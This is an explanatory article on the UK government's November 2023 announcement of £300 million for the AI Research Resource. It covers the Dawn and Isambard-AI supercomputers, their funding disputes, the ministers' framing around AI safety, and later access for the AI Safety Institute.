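# Dawn and the £300 million AI Research Resource announcement at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

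## What the government announced on 1 November 2023

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for artificial intelligence research in the United Kingdom. On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that it had tripled funding for the AIRR to £300 million. It also unveiled Dawn, a supercomputer at the University of Cambridge that would work alongside Isambard-AI, a larger machine already planned for the University of Bristol. In its press release, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, the department said that the two computers would make British AI supercomputing 30 times more powerful and that researchers would use them to study the safety of advanced AI models.

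### Compute, GPUs and petaflops

In AI, "compute" means the computing power available for a task, and developers need a great deal of it. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a computer with the right chips can do them at the same time.

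A central processing unit (CPU) can handle almost any kind of task but does relatively few calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers later found that the chips suited AI calculations. GPUs and similar specialised chips are also called accelerators. According to the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), they are orders of magnitude faster and more energy efficient than CPUs for AI work. Developers of the largest AI models run thousands of them together for weeks or months.

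A supercomputer's speed is usually measured in flops, the number of "floating point operations" it performs each second. Each operation is roughly one calculation on two numbers. A leading smartphone in 2023 could do about a trillion a second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion a second (10 to the power 15), and an "exascale" computer reaches at least 1,000 petaflops. DSIT expected Isambard-AI to deliver over 200 petaflops. The department estimated that a person making one decision every second would need 6.3 billion years to match one second of the machine's work.

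A figure in petaflops means little, though, without knowing how precise the calculations are. Simulations of the weather or a jet engine usually need each number to many digits. AI developers can use fewer digits, and chips process shorter numbers faster, so the same machine can have two very different speeds. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer reached 175 petaflops on the test used for the Top500, the standard world ranking. The review panel also credited it with 10 exaflops of "AI performance", about 57 times as much.

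### From the compute review to Bristol

The AIRR began as a recommendation of that review, which the government commissioned in the summer of 2022. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the panel of five. They reported in March 2023 that Britain had fallen behind, with 1.3% of the world's compute capacity and no machine in the global top 25. Its fastest public supercomputer, ARCHER2, ranked 28th at about 20 petaflops. Frontier, the American exascale machine at the top of the list, was 56 times as powerful. ARCHER2 also ran on CPUs, which made it poorly suited to training AI models.

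The shortage was worse for AI. The UK had no dedicated public AI computer, and its researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, then a standard high-end AI chip. Leonardo had about 14,000, and Perlmutter, a public machine in the United States, had about 6,000. Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. The panel cited a chemistry project by Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind that needed 850,000 hours of GPU time, enough to occupy 1,000 GPUs for five weeks. The researchers used a German supercomputer because no British public facility could have done the work.

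The panel's sixth recommendation was therefore to increase AI compute "immediately and significantly". The panel asked the government to set up an AI Research Resource by summer 2023, with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators, datasets and skilled staff, open to academics and companies. It chose 3,000 after looking at what British academics already had, what competing countries were buying and what a large training run required. Earlier training runs had used fewer. French researchers had trained a language model called BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, and a Chinese team had used 768 for more than two months on another model.

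It would still have been small compared with what companies were using. The panel cited a suggestion from Anthropic, an American AI developer, that the US public sector would need about 100,000 GPUs to compete with private laboratories. The leading AI supercomputers had passed that number by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The panel had the narrower aim of keeping British researchers competitive and stopping them from leaving universities, or the country, for lack of chips. It raised safety mainly as a matter of oversight that the government "may wish to consider".

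A separate recommendation in the same review called for a general-purpose exascale computer by 2026. The two projects are easy to confuse, partly because the government first funded them together. In his *Spring Budget 2023 speech* on 15 March, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt (2023), said that AI "needs computing horsepower" and committed around £900 million, but he mentioned only the exascale machine. The next day DSIT announced in the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023) that the same £900 million also covered the AIRR. A week later the science minister, George Freeman (2023), said in *ICT*, a written answer to Parliament, that the spending was subject to business case approval and that the first investments were due that year. In November DSIT dated the AIRR's original £100 million to the March funding announcement.

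On 13 September 2023 DSIT announced Bristol as the site in *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*. The machine, Isambard-AI, would be named after Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Victorian engineer of the city's suspension bridge. DSIT promised "thousands" of GPUs but didn't give an exact number, a price, an opening date or a manufacturer. It also treated Isambard-AI and the AIRR as the same thing, a single cluster in Bristol. By then the panel's summer deadline had passed and no computer had been built. In October the government picked Edinburgh for the exascale project.

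### The summit

Rishi Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre, to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models at the time. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists them all. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models. New public supercomputers fitted the attendees' shared ambition to invest in governments' own AI capability, so that officials could examine the technology for themselves. Ministers described this ambition to Parliament a week later (UK Parliament, *Update on the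 AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

### The announcement, item by item

DSIT raised its investment in the AIRR from £100 million to £300 million. The University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023) describes the £225 million for Isambard-AI as part of that £300 million.

Bristol would get a computer with 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips for that money, well above the 3,000 accelerators the review panel requested. DSIT called it ten times faster than the UK's quickest existing machine. Its 200 petaflops would be ten times ARCHER2's 20.

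Dawn was smaller, with over 1,000 Intel chips and water cooling to cut its power consumption. DSIT wanted it for work on fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling, and expected it to be running within two months. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, expected it to be fully operational by the end of the year (*£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, 2023). But Paul Calleja, director of research computing at the University of Cambridge, called the first phase "deployed and ready to use now" in a university statement. He also hoped for a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance, which DSIT did not promise in its announcement.

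DSIT and UKRI used different baselines for the thirtyfold figure. DSIT promised researchers "more than 30-times the capacity" of the country's largest public AI computing tools. UKRI wrote of at least a thirtyfold increase in the UK's AI supercomputing capacity, which seems to be a comparison with everything the country had. Neither body named the machines it was counting or explained how it calculated the figure.

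The UK government said the machines would be running from summer 2024. Bristol planned to give some users earlier access, from March 2024, through Isambard 3, a smaller supercomputer it was about to install on the same site.

DSIT said the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth that studied the risks of the most advanced models, would have "priority access" to the machines for its work on dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks. It did not say what share of computing time this meant. The AI Safety Institute would also use the machines, and DSIT expected other researchers to use them for drug discovery and clean energy. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, linked the whole investment to British leadership in AI safety.

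Much of this was already public. The government had announced the AIRR and its first £100 million in March, and had settled Isambard-AI's name and location in September, when Donelan also mentioned the Taskforce as a user. The 1 November announcement added Dawn, another £200 million, and the Bristol machine's builder, chip count, opening date and £225 million price. It also expanded the AIRR from the one Bristol computer planned in September to two computers in different cities, with chips from rival manufacturers.

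### Who did what

DSIT provided the public money and made the announcement. UKRI helped to deliver the AIRR. Tom Griffin of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of UKRI's research councils, led UKRI's work on it. The two universities would house and run the machines.

Calleja's department at Cambridge had been working on Dawn for some time before it became public. In a slide presentation, Calleja (2025) described two years of joint design with Dell, Intel, StackHPC and public bodies including the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which wanted the machine for its fusion research. Dawn was delivered eight weeks after the purchase order and entered the Top500 three weeks later. Dell supplied 256 servers. Each holds two Intel CPUs and four Intel GPUs, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Intel, Dell power UK’s fastest AI Supercomputer* (2023), for a total of 1,024 GPUs.

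Intel was an unusual choice, because most AI developers used Nvidia's GPUs and wrote their programs with Nvidia's software, CUDA. Calleja explained the decision in an interview for Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*. Programs written for CUDA tie developers to one supplier, whereas Intel's oneAPI tools let them write code that also runs on other makers' chips. Calleja thought that a country spending hundreds of millions of pounds on hardware should put about two-thirds into the market leader and the rest into building up a competitor, to improve price, delivery times and security. Intel and Dell had also offered to pay for Dawn's first phase, which probably helped their case.

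Simon McIntosh-Smith and Sadaf Alam led the Isambard-AI project at the University of Bristol. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) would build the computer and install it in a self-contained data centre at the National Composites Centre, on a science park that serves Bristol and Bath. Nvidia would supply its GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. On the day of the announcement, the university had not completed its agreement with HPE. Their relationship "remains subject to contract", according to *The University of Bristol awarded £225m from Government* (2023), a statement from GW4, an alliance of four universities that includes Bristol.

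StackHPC, a small company based in Bristol, had the job of connecting the two sites. Its software, Scientific OpenStack, gives a supercomputer an interface like those of commercial cloud services. This was meant to let engineers and scientists who are "not versed in the complexities of supercomputer systems" use one, as the company's chief executive wrote the day after the announcement (Taylor (2023), in *Cambridge University announces Dawn*). UKRI planned to run the software as a layer over both machines, so that researchers could use them concurrently.

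Connecting the two computers lets people access both through a shared layer of software, but does not combine them into a single larger computer. In practice, a large training run would stay at one site, because the computers use different chips and are most of the width of England apart.

Work on a shared way to access the two machines began only in March 2024, with a demonstrator project called AIRRFED. It lets researchers sign in with their home university's credentials, see how much computing time they have and access either machine through a web portal. Funders can award computing time and monitor how researchers use it. A year later, Calleja reported that Bristol was already bringing all its users in through the portal and that Cambridge would follow "very shortly".

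## How ministers presented it and how the press reported it

DSIT and UKRI announced the computers in separate press releases, each with its own statement from Michelle Donelan. She linked the purchase to AI safety in both, but gave safety as the reason for it only in the DSIT statement.

### Donelan's two statements

Speaking for DSIT in the UK government release, Donelan began by warning that frontier AI models were "becoming exponentially more powerful". She said researchers needed tools to "delve into how this complicated technology works", and that investing in supercomputers would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety". She gave no measure of the models' power, so by "exponentially" she probably just meant very fast, not the strict sense of multiplying by the same factor in each period.

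She argued that AI models were advancing quickly and that understanding them takes computing power, so the government should buy some. She also made a case for using AI, as distinct from studying its risks, when she said that Britain was taking the opportunity to lead the world "in adopting this technology safely", so that people could have "healthier, easier and longer lives".

In the UKRI release, she started from Britain's existing lead in "safe and responsible development". She said "turbocharging our public AI compute capacity" would let researchers and industry "truly maximise the potential of the technology in the safest way possible". She left out the growing power of the models and the need to find out how they work. Her statement for DSIT presented safety as something to research, but here she presented it as a condition on using AI.

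Donelan also told UKRI's readers that Dawn would be "another catalyst of scientific discovery and innovation" and would cement Britain's place as a leader in AI safety. She didn't explain how, and AI safety was not among the three fields DSIT had named for Dawn. Tom Griffin, who led UKRI's work on the AIRR, did not mention safety in his statement. He compared AI to the industrial revolution and said British scientists needed the tools to "explore and advance this burgeoning new field".

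Safety had become more prominent since September, when DSIT chose Bristol. Donelan said then that Isambard-AI would help experts "harness the game-changing potential of AI", citing the "mission-critical work" of the Frontier AI Taskforce as one example (quoted in Total Telecom's *UK's fastest supercomputer switched on*). In November, DSIT put the Taskforce and the safety of advanced models in the first sentence of its release. The original case for the AIRR, made in the March 2023 compute review, was that it would keep British researchers competitive.

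### Speeches and Parliament

Ministers barely mentioned the supercomputers in their main public remarks around the summit. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan talked about the risks of frontier AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the next two summits. She mentioned demonstrations by the Taskforce but not Dawn, Isambard-AI or the £300 million.

Rishi Sunak and Ian Hogarth did not mention the computers either when the government launched the AI Safety Institute the next day. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak promised "vital research into the capabilities and risks of this fast-moving technology". Hogarth, who stayed on as chair when the Taskforce became the institute, welcomed the support of other governments and of AI companies. Further down the page, officials wrote that the institute's researchers would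 have the compute they needed, partly from the AIRR, and extended the Taskforce's "priority access" to the new body. Julian David, chief executive of the trade association techUK, was one of the few supporters quoted there who mentioned computing power, calling it "vital" that the institute have enough.

Donelan reported to the House of Commons on 9 November. She opened by saying that Britain had 1% of the world's population and the third largest AI sector. She then described the declaration and an agreement to let governments test new models before their release, but she did not mention the computers until an opposition MP asked about them.

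Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, pointed out that, according to the institute's own policy paper, its research would depend on access to compute. He added that earlier in the year the government had had less computing power than Finland and Italy, and asked how much of the AIRR was "available and operational". Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Donelan's reply that the government had allocated £900 million to the exascale programme in Edinburgh and £300 million, "triple the original amount announced", to the Bristol and Cambridge computers. She said the first of these would "come on stream this year".

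Her answer implied that neither machine was in service yet, eight days after Paul Calleja of Cambridge had called Dawn "ready to use now". She also did not say how much computing time the institute would get, although Rodda had not explicitly asked about its share.

### Safety, science and national standing

Companies run their most advanced AI models on their own servers, so an outside tester can send a model thousands of questions and study the answers without owning many chips. Researchers need large numbers of GPUs for other kinds of safety work, such as running openly available models themselves, examining the calculations inside a model, or training one with a deliberate flaw to see whether they can detect and remove it. The AIRR was therefore more useful for safety research than for much of the pre-release testing that Donelan emphasised in Parliament, for which the institute most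 needed the companies' cooperation.

The scientific case was more specific, at least for Dawn. The UK Atomic Energy Authority hopes to supply fusion power to the national grid in the 2040s and cannot afford to build and rebuild prototype power stations until one works. In *New supercomputers will put the UK 'first in the queue'*, Duckett's article for the trade magazine *The Chemical Engineer*, Calleja said engineers would instead create "a complete digital reality of the power plant" and test it on a computer first. Dawn's partners expected to design STEP, a prototype reactor, in a shared virtual environment of this kind. Neither DSIT nor UKRI described a safety project in comparable detail. DSIT named bioweapons and cyberattacks as subjects for the Taskforce, but did not say what its researchers would run on the machines.

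The universities and manufacturers gave more weight to science and national prestige. The University of Bristol said the £225 million for Isambard-AI would "make the UK a world leader in AI", a broader claim than Donelan's about AI safety. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directed the Isambard project, said robotics, big data, climate research and drug discovery would benefit. A text about Dawn on the hardware news site TechPowerUp presented the machine as "A New Dawn for UK's Scientific Research Communities" and treated "safe use" of AI as a secondary purpose.

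Nvidia concentrated on the economy. Its blog post *Turing's Mill* repeated Donelan's earlier figures that AI contributed more than £3.7 billion to the British economy and employed more than 50,000 people. Ian Buck, a vice president at the company, said the British investment showed how important it was for nations "to create their own infrastructure". Nvidia sells that infrastructure, so it had a commercial interest in this view.

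The trade association techUK went furthest in the other direction. Its *Key announcements from the Global AI Safety Summit* describes the £300 million as investment in the AIRR "for the AI Safety Institute". This is misleading because, although the institute would have priority, the government was buying the computers for academics and companies across the country, as the compute review had recommended.

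The same GPUs can simulate a reactor one day and train a test model the next. But GPU time spent on fusion is not available for safety work, so the balance between these purposes depends on how the operators divide the time. Donelan and the two public bodies did not address how the time would be divided in their statements.

### The coverage

Technology news sites relied heavily on DSIT's release but chose different headlines. UKTN's *UK triples funding for supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol* led with the tripled funding and said it would help researchers assess the safety of advanced models. Other outlets focused on the Bristol machine, which accounted for three-quarters of the money. The Next Web's *UK invests £225M to create one of world's most powerful AI supercomputers* (2023) mentioned the machine in its headline and opening sentence, and Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023)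 also had the £225 million in its headline.

Dawn got much less attention. UKTN covered its chips, uses and start date in two sentences. The Next Web gave it one paragraph near the end, much of it in DSIT's own words. Neither site gave a price for Dawn or pointed out that DSIT had not published one.

The Next Web quoted Donelan as speaking "at the summit" and Silicon UK quoted her "at Bletchley Park". DSIT had also introduced her statement as part of an announcement at the event. But the words are not in her opening speech, and reporters could have taken them from the release. The Next Web also changed "we have made it clear" to "We are making it clear". UKTN ended its version before the line about leading the world in AI safety.

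Duckett did more reporting of his own. Calleja told him that Dawn had reached about 20 petaflops in a recent test, a figure DSIT had not included in its release. (Data Center Dynamics later raised doubts about Dawn's speed.) He also spoke to the fusion research side of the project, which mattered to his readers, chemical engineers, some of whom design fuel and cooling systems for reactors. His article first defines a petaflop as a thousand billion calculations a second, which is a thousand times too low, but gives the correct figure further down.

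He also collected reactions to the summit from four experts. Marc de Kamps, a computer scientist at the University of Leeds, thought the declaration was too vague about how governments would reach their goals and about involving the public. Rashik Parmar, head of the professional body BCS, wanted people in high-stakes AI jobs to be licensed. The other two, from engineering institutions, spoke about training and about engineers' experience of making technology safe. None discussed whether the supercomputers were a good purchase or whether safety researchers would get enough time on them.

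This coverage included little criticism of the computers, probably in part because reporters had a bigger story in China signing a declaration alongside the United States. The news about Isambard-AI was also already seven weeks old. The only clear doubt about the project concerned its electricity supply.

### The electricity concern

UKTN ended its November article by citing concerns, which it attributed to *The Telegraph*, that a lack of grid electricity for the GPUs could hamper the project. It did not identify who was concerned or give the size of the possible shortage. UKTN had printed the same sentence in September, in *Bristol to home UK’s ‘most powerful’ supercomputer for AI research* (2023), so the concern was originally about Isambard-AI alone and arose before DSIT had announced how many chips the machine would have.

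The power supply determined the size of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI supercomputer. In *Building Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith recalled that officials had asked him what his limit would be if money were no object. He answered that it would be the power supply at the Bristol site, which was up to five megawatts. The government then told the university to design a five-megawatt computer and asked what it would cost.

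There is little sign that a power shortage then delayed construction. McIntosh-Smith mentioned no such delay, and in July 2025 the local network operator, National Grid Electricity Distribution, completed a new five-megawatt connection for the machine in three weeks, according to Electrical Review's *NGED delivers 5 MW grid connection to UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025). Five megawatts is also small compared with the private AI sites ministers planned in the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which could each draw at least 500 megawatts by 2030.

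### What came of priority access

DSIT and UKRI did not define "priority access" in their releases. On a shared supercomputer, users submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts them as chips become free. Priority usually means that a user's jobs move up the queue, so they start sooner when the machine is busy. It does not guarantee any particular amount of computing time.

The promise affected the design of Isambard-AI. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), the Bristol team wrote that the machine "must support the UK's AI Safety Institute mission" as well as open academic research. It therefore had to meet government requirements for cybersecurity and for controlling who could log in. The team designed it only for material classified as Official, the lowest of the government's three security levels. Safety work classified as Secret or Top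 Secret, which could include some weapons research, would have to run elsewhere.

McIntosh-Smith confirmed in early 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was "an early user" of Isambard-AI. When a small first phase with 168 GPUs went into service in 2024, its manufacturer, HPE, said the system would let "organisations like the AI Safety Institute" train models at scale. HPE expected research results as early as May, according to the National Composites Centre's *Ground-breaking moment for science, innovation and technology*.

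The Labour government strengthened the commitment in July 2025. In its roadmap, it guaranteed the body, by then called the AI Security Institute, a "dedicated" track on the AIRR, which the institute would divide among projects as it saw fit. The planned uses were evaluating models, analysing the risks of the most advanced ones and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A reserved allocation is worth more than a better place in the queue because other users cannot take it, but ministers did not publish its size.

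Some of this time has gone to researchers outside government. Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, thanked the institute for access to Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. It wrote that the work was "made possible only by" this support. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) lists "frontier AI safety" among the machine's uses, alongside dementia research and dairy farming.

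So the institute did get access to the AIRR, and safety researchers did use it, but how much they used it is unclear. Donelan did not specify a share of computing time in 2023, and the roadmap gives neither a share nor a number of GPU hours. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets a limit of 20,000 GPU hours over three months for small companies on one access route, which is about four hours' work for the whole of Isambard-AI. There is no comparable public figure for the institute, so outsiders cannot check how much of the £300 million went towards the purpose that DSIT put first.

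An official evaluation was supposed to look at safety. The contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists the programme's objectives as better access to compute, leading to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and, last, "safer AI". London Economics carried out the evaluation and reported in 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, cites 414 projects from 43 universities in his account of the findings, but gives no figure for safety work.

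Salmon reports that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics studied. If so, priority access probably made little difference to the institute or to other researchers. Demand has since begun to strain capacity, partly because of the computing time promised to start-ups through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. The roadmap guarantees Sovereign AI a dedicated track on the same terms as the institute's.

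## The £300 million and where it went

The Spring Budget of March 2023 included about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource (AIRR). DSIT and UKRI later gave the AIRR's share as £100 million, which left £800 million for the exascale machine. On 1 November, DSIT raised the AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million.

### Where the extra £200 million came from

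Neither DSIT nor UKRI said in its release where the extra £200 million came from or over how many years they would spend the total. The extra could have been new money from the Treasury, money DSIT moved from other programmes, or money ministers took from the exascale project.

The extra £200 million probably did not come from the exascale project. When the Labour government shelved that computer in August 2024, officials still put its cost at £800 million, which is what remained of the £900 million Budget sum after the AIRR's original £100 million. The combined promise had therefore grown to £1.1 billion. The figures Donelan gave MPs on 9 November added up to £1.2 billion, so she seems to have counted the AIRR's first £100 million twice.

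It is harder to tell whether the Treasury or DSIT provided the money. Chancellors usually save new Treasury funding for a Budget or an Autumn Statement, and the next Autumn Statement was three weeks away. That makes a transfer within existing science budgets somewhat more likely, but the evidence is circumstantial. The AIRR gained £200 million either way, but a transfer would have left less for other DSIT programmes.

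### Who paid for Dawn

Bristol's £225 million leaves £75 million of the total. DSIT gave no breakdown of this remainder and no price for Dawn.

The simplest reading is that Dawn cost £75 million. ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* reports that the government awarded Dell £75 million, but gives no source. DSIT mentioned no such award in its release. The reporter may have got the figure from one of the companies or by subtracting £225 million from £300 million.

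Data Center Dynamics gave a very different account in 2024, reporting that Intel and Dell had offered to "fully fund" Dawn's first phase. The offer doesn't prove that they paid for all of it, and in the same article Paul Calleja of Cambridge said more cautiously that the companies had "invested significantly". He called the arrangement a "win-win" because the companies got their technology into use and the government got access to an innovative system. Intel had a good reason to be generous, since a national supercomputer would show that researchers could do serious AI work on its chips.

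The partners' statements suggest they shared the cost of Dawn. Intel's *UK's Fastest AI Supercomputer* (2023), a joint announcement with Dell and Cambridge, describes a partnership between the three with "additional investment from UK Research and Innovation". Cambridge's statement, which the trade site I-Connect007 republished, credits UKRI with supporting Dawn and the partnership with bringing "inward investment", which normally means money from foreign companies. UKRI also listed Intel and Dell as collaborators in the AIRR, alongside the government and the two universities, but not HPE or Nvidia, which were supplying the much larger Bristol machine. This could mean that Intel and Dell were contributing money as well as selling equipment, although HPE may have been omitted because its agreement with Bristol was still unsigned.

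Dawn's cost can be roughly estimated from Isambard-AI's £225 million, which works out at about £41,000 for each of its 5,448 chips, including the data centre. At that rate, Dawn's 1,024 GPUs would have cost about £42 million. The real figure was probably lower, because Cambridge installed them in an existing data centre. So £75 million looks like too much for Dawn's first phase, even if taxpayers paid for all of it. Some of the money probably went on other things, such as running costs or connecting the two sites, which DSIT said the investment would also cover.

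The most likely explanation is that Intel and Dell paid for much of the hardware and UKRI for at least part of the rest, but this is an inference. A parliamentary answer from June 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not settle this. The minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about dates rather than prices, and replied that DSIT did not centrally hold the dates when the individual chips in the two machines were procured. UKRI's grant to Cambridge or the university's contract with Dell would show who paid.

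The government was more open about the funding for a later expansion at Cambridge. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI.

### Another £500 million

The government promised the AIRR a further £500 million in the Autumn Statement later that month, which would have brought its funding to £800 million. Donelan said this would give "AI start-ups and other businesses access to cutting edge compute", according to Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* (2024). She also wanted to make Britain the best place in the world to found an AI start-up. In the passage the magazine quotes, she gave productivity, innovation and scientific discovery as reasons for the money but did not mention safety, which had been her main argument for the £300 million three weeks earlier.

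Data Center Dynamics described the whole £500 million as money for Dawn's second phase, which Cambridge never built. The government had promised the money to the AIRR in general.

Reporters understandably had trouble keeping the amounts apart. The two funding promises for the AIRR totalled £800 million, the same as the separate figure for Edinburgh. Public Finance reported the announced funding for the AIRR as around £900 million, but that was the Budget figure for the AIRR and Edinburgh together.

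### Labour shelves £1.3 billion

Labour won the July 2024 general election. At the end of that month, the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told MPs that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion "black hole" in the public finances, and she asked departments to find £3.1 billion in savings, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Within days, DSIT confirmed that it would not go ahead with £1.3 billion of computing projects. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* lists these as £800 million for the Edinburgh exascale computer and the £500 million for the AIRR.

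The government kept the original £300 million when it cancelled £1.3 billion in AI funding. DSIT said the £300 million was already in place and that the department had distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. DSIT also said the previous government had announced the £1.3 billion but never put it into the department's spending plans.

A British government can easily announce spending that no department has the budget for. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for a few years at a time in spending reviews, and the budgets at the time of the announcement ran only to March 2025. The University of Edinburgh expected to start installing its computer in 2025, so most of the bill would have come in years for which DSIT had no settled budget. Longer commitments are rare. In 2026 only two DSIT programmes had budgets that extended beyond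 the current spending review, according to *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog.

Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine, and its principal asked for an urgent meeting with Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor. The businessman Chris van der Kuyl called the decision "idiotic". Sue Daley of techUK told the BBC that ministers needed to make new proposals quickly or Britain would lose out to its competitors.

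Kyle defended himself before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that November, saying that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" confirming any of the funding (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He denied having cut the exascale computer, arguing that "the programme did not exist in the first place". He said he could have taken £1.3 billion from the rest of his budget, tried to find more money, or carried on with "smoke and mirrors" by talking about the projects without admitting there was no money for them. He complained about having to apologise for another government's promises.

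The Conservatives disagreed. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, told reporters that his party had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion for 2024/25 and promised a further 10% in its manifesto. He said in a post that City AM quoted that AI and exascale computing were "both beneficiaries" of the increase. He added that when the election was called, officials had told ministers that DSIT would probably underspend its budget that year.

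Kyle had the stronger argument about the budget. Griffith did not point to an allocation for either project in those statements. A one-year underspend would not pay for an £800 million computer over several years, and the manifesto increase depended on winning the election. Even the original £900 million had been subject to business case approval. Still, the underspend Griffith cited suggests that DSIT may have had enough money to keep some work going in the first year.

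But Kyle went too far in saying that the programme did not exist. The government had chosen a site, and the university had put up a building because of that choice. The National Audit Office found that DSIT and UKRI had developed a proposal for an exascale system, and attributed its cancellation in 2024 to "short-term affordability challenges". The plan existed but lacked funding, and Kyle's own list of choices shows that he could have looked for the money elsewhere.

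Coveney and Highfield (2024), two supercomputer users, blamed both governments in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. They wrote that it had been unclear from the start where all the money would come from, and that the cancellation confirmed their suspicion. They wanted plans that would last decades and not depend on individual ministers. They also criticised how the government was using the money it did spend, writing that policymakers had kept researchers who run conventional simulations "at arm's length" from Isambard-AI, even though its GPUs would suit that work too. Coveney had a personal stake in this because he simulates blood flow through the human body.

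In January 2025 Labour said it would expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and the government later put the extra spending on compute at £1 billion, twice the £500 million it had withdrawn from the AIRR. The government also revived the Edinburgh project in a different form. The National Audit Office gives a budget of £750 million to build the new computer and run it for five years, with a start date of December 2027. The computer will reach exascale speed only in the best case. Edinburgh's early spending proved useful, because the computer could not start even then if the university had not already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection.

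### £250 million or £350 million

Officials have since given two other totals for the AIRR's first two computers. In February 2025, a contract notice on Contracts Finder described the AIRR as "a £250m project" made up of investments in Cambridge and Bristol. Five months later, DSIT and UKRI said in their user guidance that the UK government would have invested around £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Neither document includes a breakdown or explains how its total relates to the £300 million.

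The two figures probably measure different things, since officials went on using both. The £350 million was still on the UK government page in June 2026, and Salmon gave £250 million for the initial stage in November. The lower figure could look like a cut because DSIT had said in August 2024 that the £300 million would continue as planned, and the notice appeared only six months later with £50 million less.

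*Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025), a slide presentation by one of the leaders of the Isambard-AI project in Bristol, is the best clue to where the money went. It puts the cost of the machine, including its data centre and cooling, at more than £200 million, and the total investment over five years at more than £300 million. The difference is probably mostly running costs of roughly £15 million to £20 million a year.

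That would be reasonable for a machine of this size. Running at five megawatts around the clock would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 25p per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about £11 million a year, before staff, repairs and software.

If so, £250 million would be roughly the cost of setting up both computers, and £350 million would also cover several years of running them. The original £300 million may have covered construction and a shorter period of operation. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and other explanations are possible, such as DSIT adding money after 2023 or leaving out a contribution it had originally counted.

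Subtracting Bristol's £225 million from £250 million leaves £25 million for Cambridge, well below both the £75 million that ITPro reported and the £42 million estimate based on Isambard-AI's price per chip. If the £250 million includes all the public money spent on setting up Dawn, Intel and Dell probably paid a substantial part of the cost.

UKRI's accounts may not help distinguish construction costs from running costs. Governments normally separate capital spending, on things that last, from day-to-day spending. But the National Audit Office notes that all of UKRI's expenditure counts as capital, including routine maintenance. Any AIRR money that passed through UKRI would therefore be recorded as capital, whether it was spent on buying GPUs or repairing them.

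## Dawn, the thirtyfold claim and the delivery dates

Dawn has 1,024 Intel Max 1550 GPUs, each with up to 128 gigabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's A100, the GPU many British researchers were using in 2023, had at most 80 gigabytes. A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so engineers have to split an AI model across several GPUs if it doesn't fit on one.

Liquid carries heat away from metal plates attached to Dawn's hottest components. Cambridge's data centre was about ten years old, but Paul Calleja's team had designed it with water cooling in mind. According to Data Center Dynamics, cooling and other overheads add 14% to the electricity the computers use.

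### Why Calleja chose Intel

Calleja wanted to avoid depending on Nvidia and to encourage a competitor. He also pointed out that investment cycles last about 30 years for large scientific software projects but only about four for hardware. A program may therefore need to outlast seven generations of chips, which is a good reason to write code that runs on more than one company's chips.

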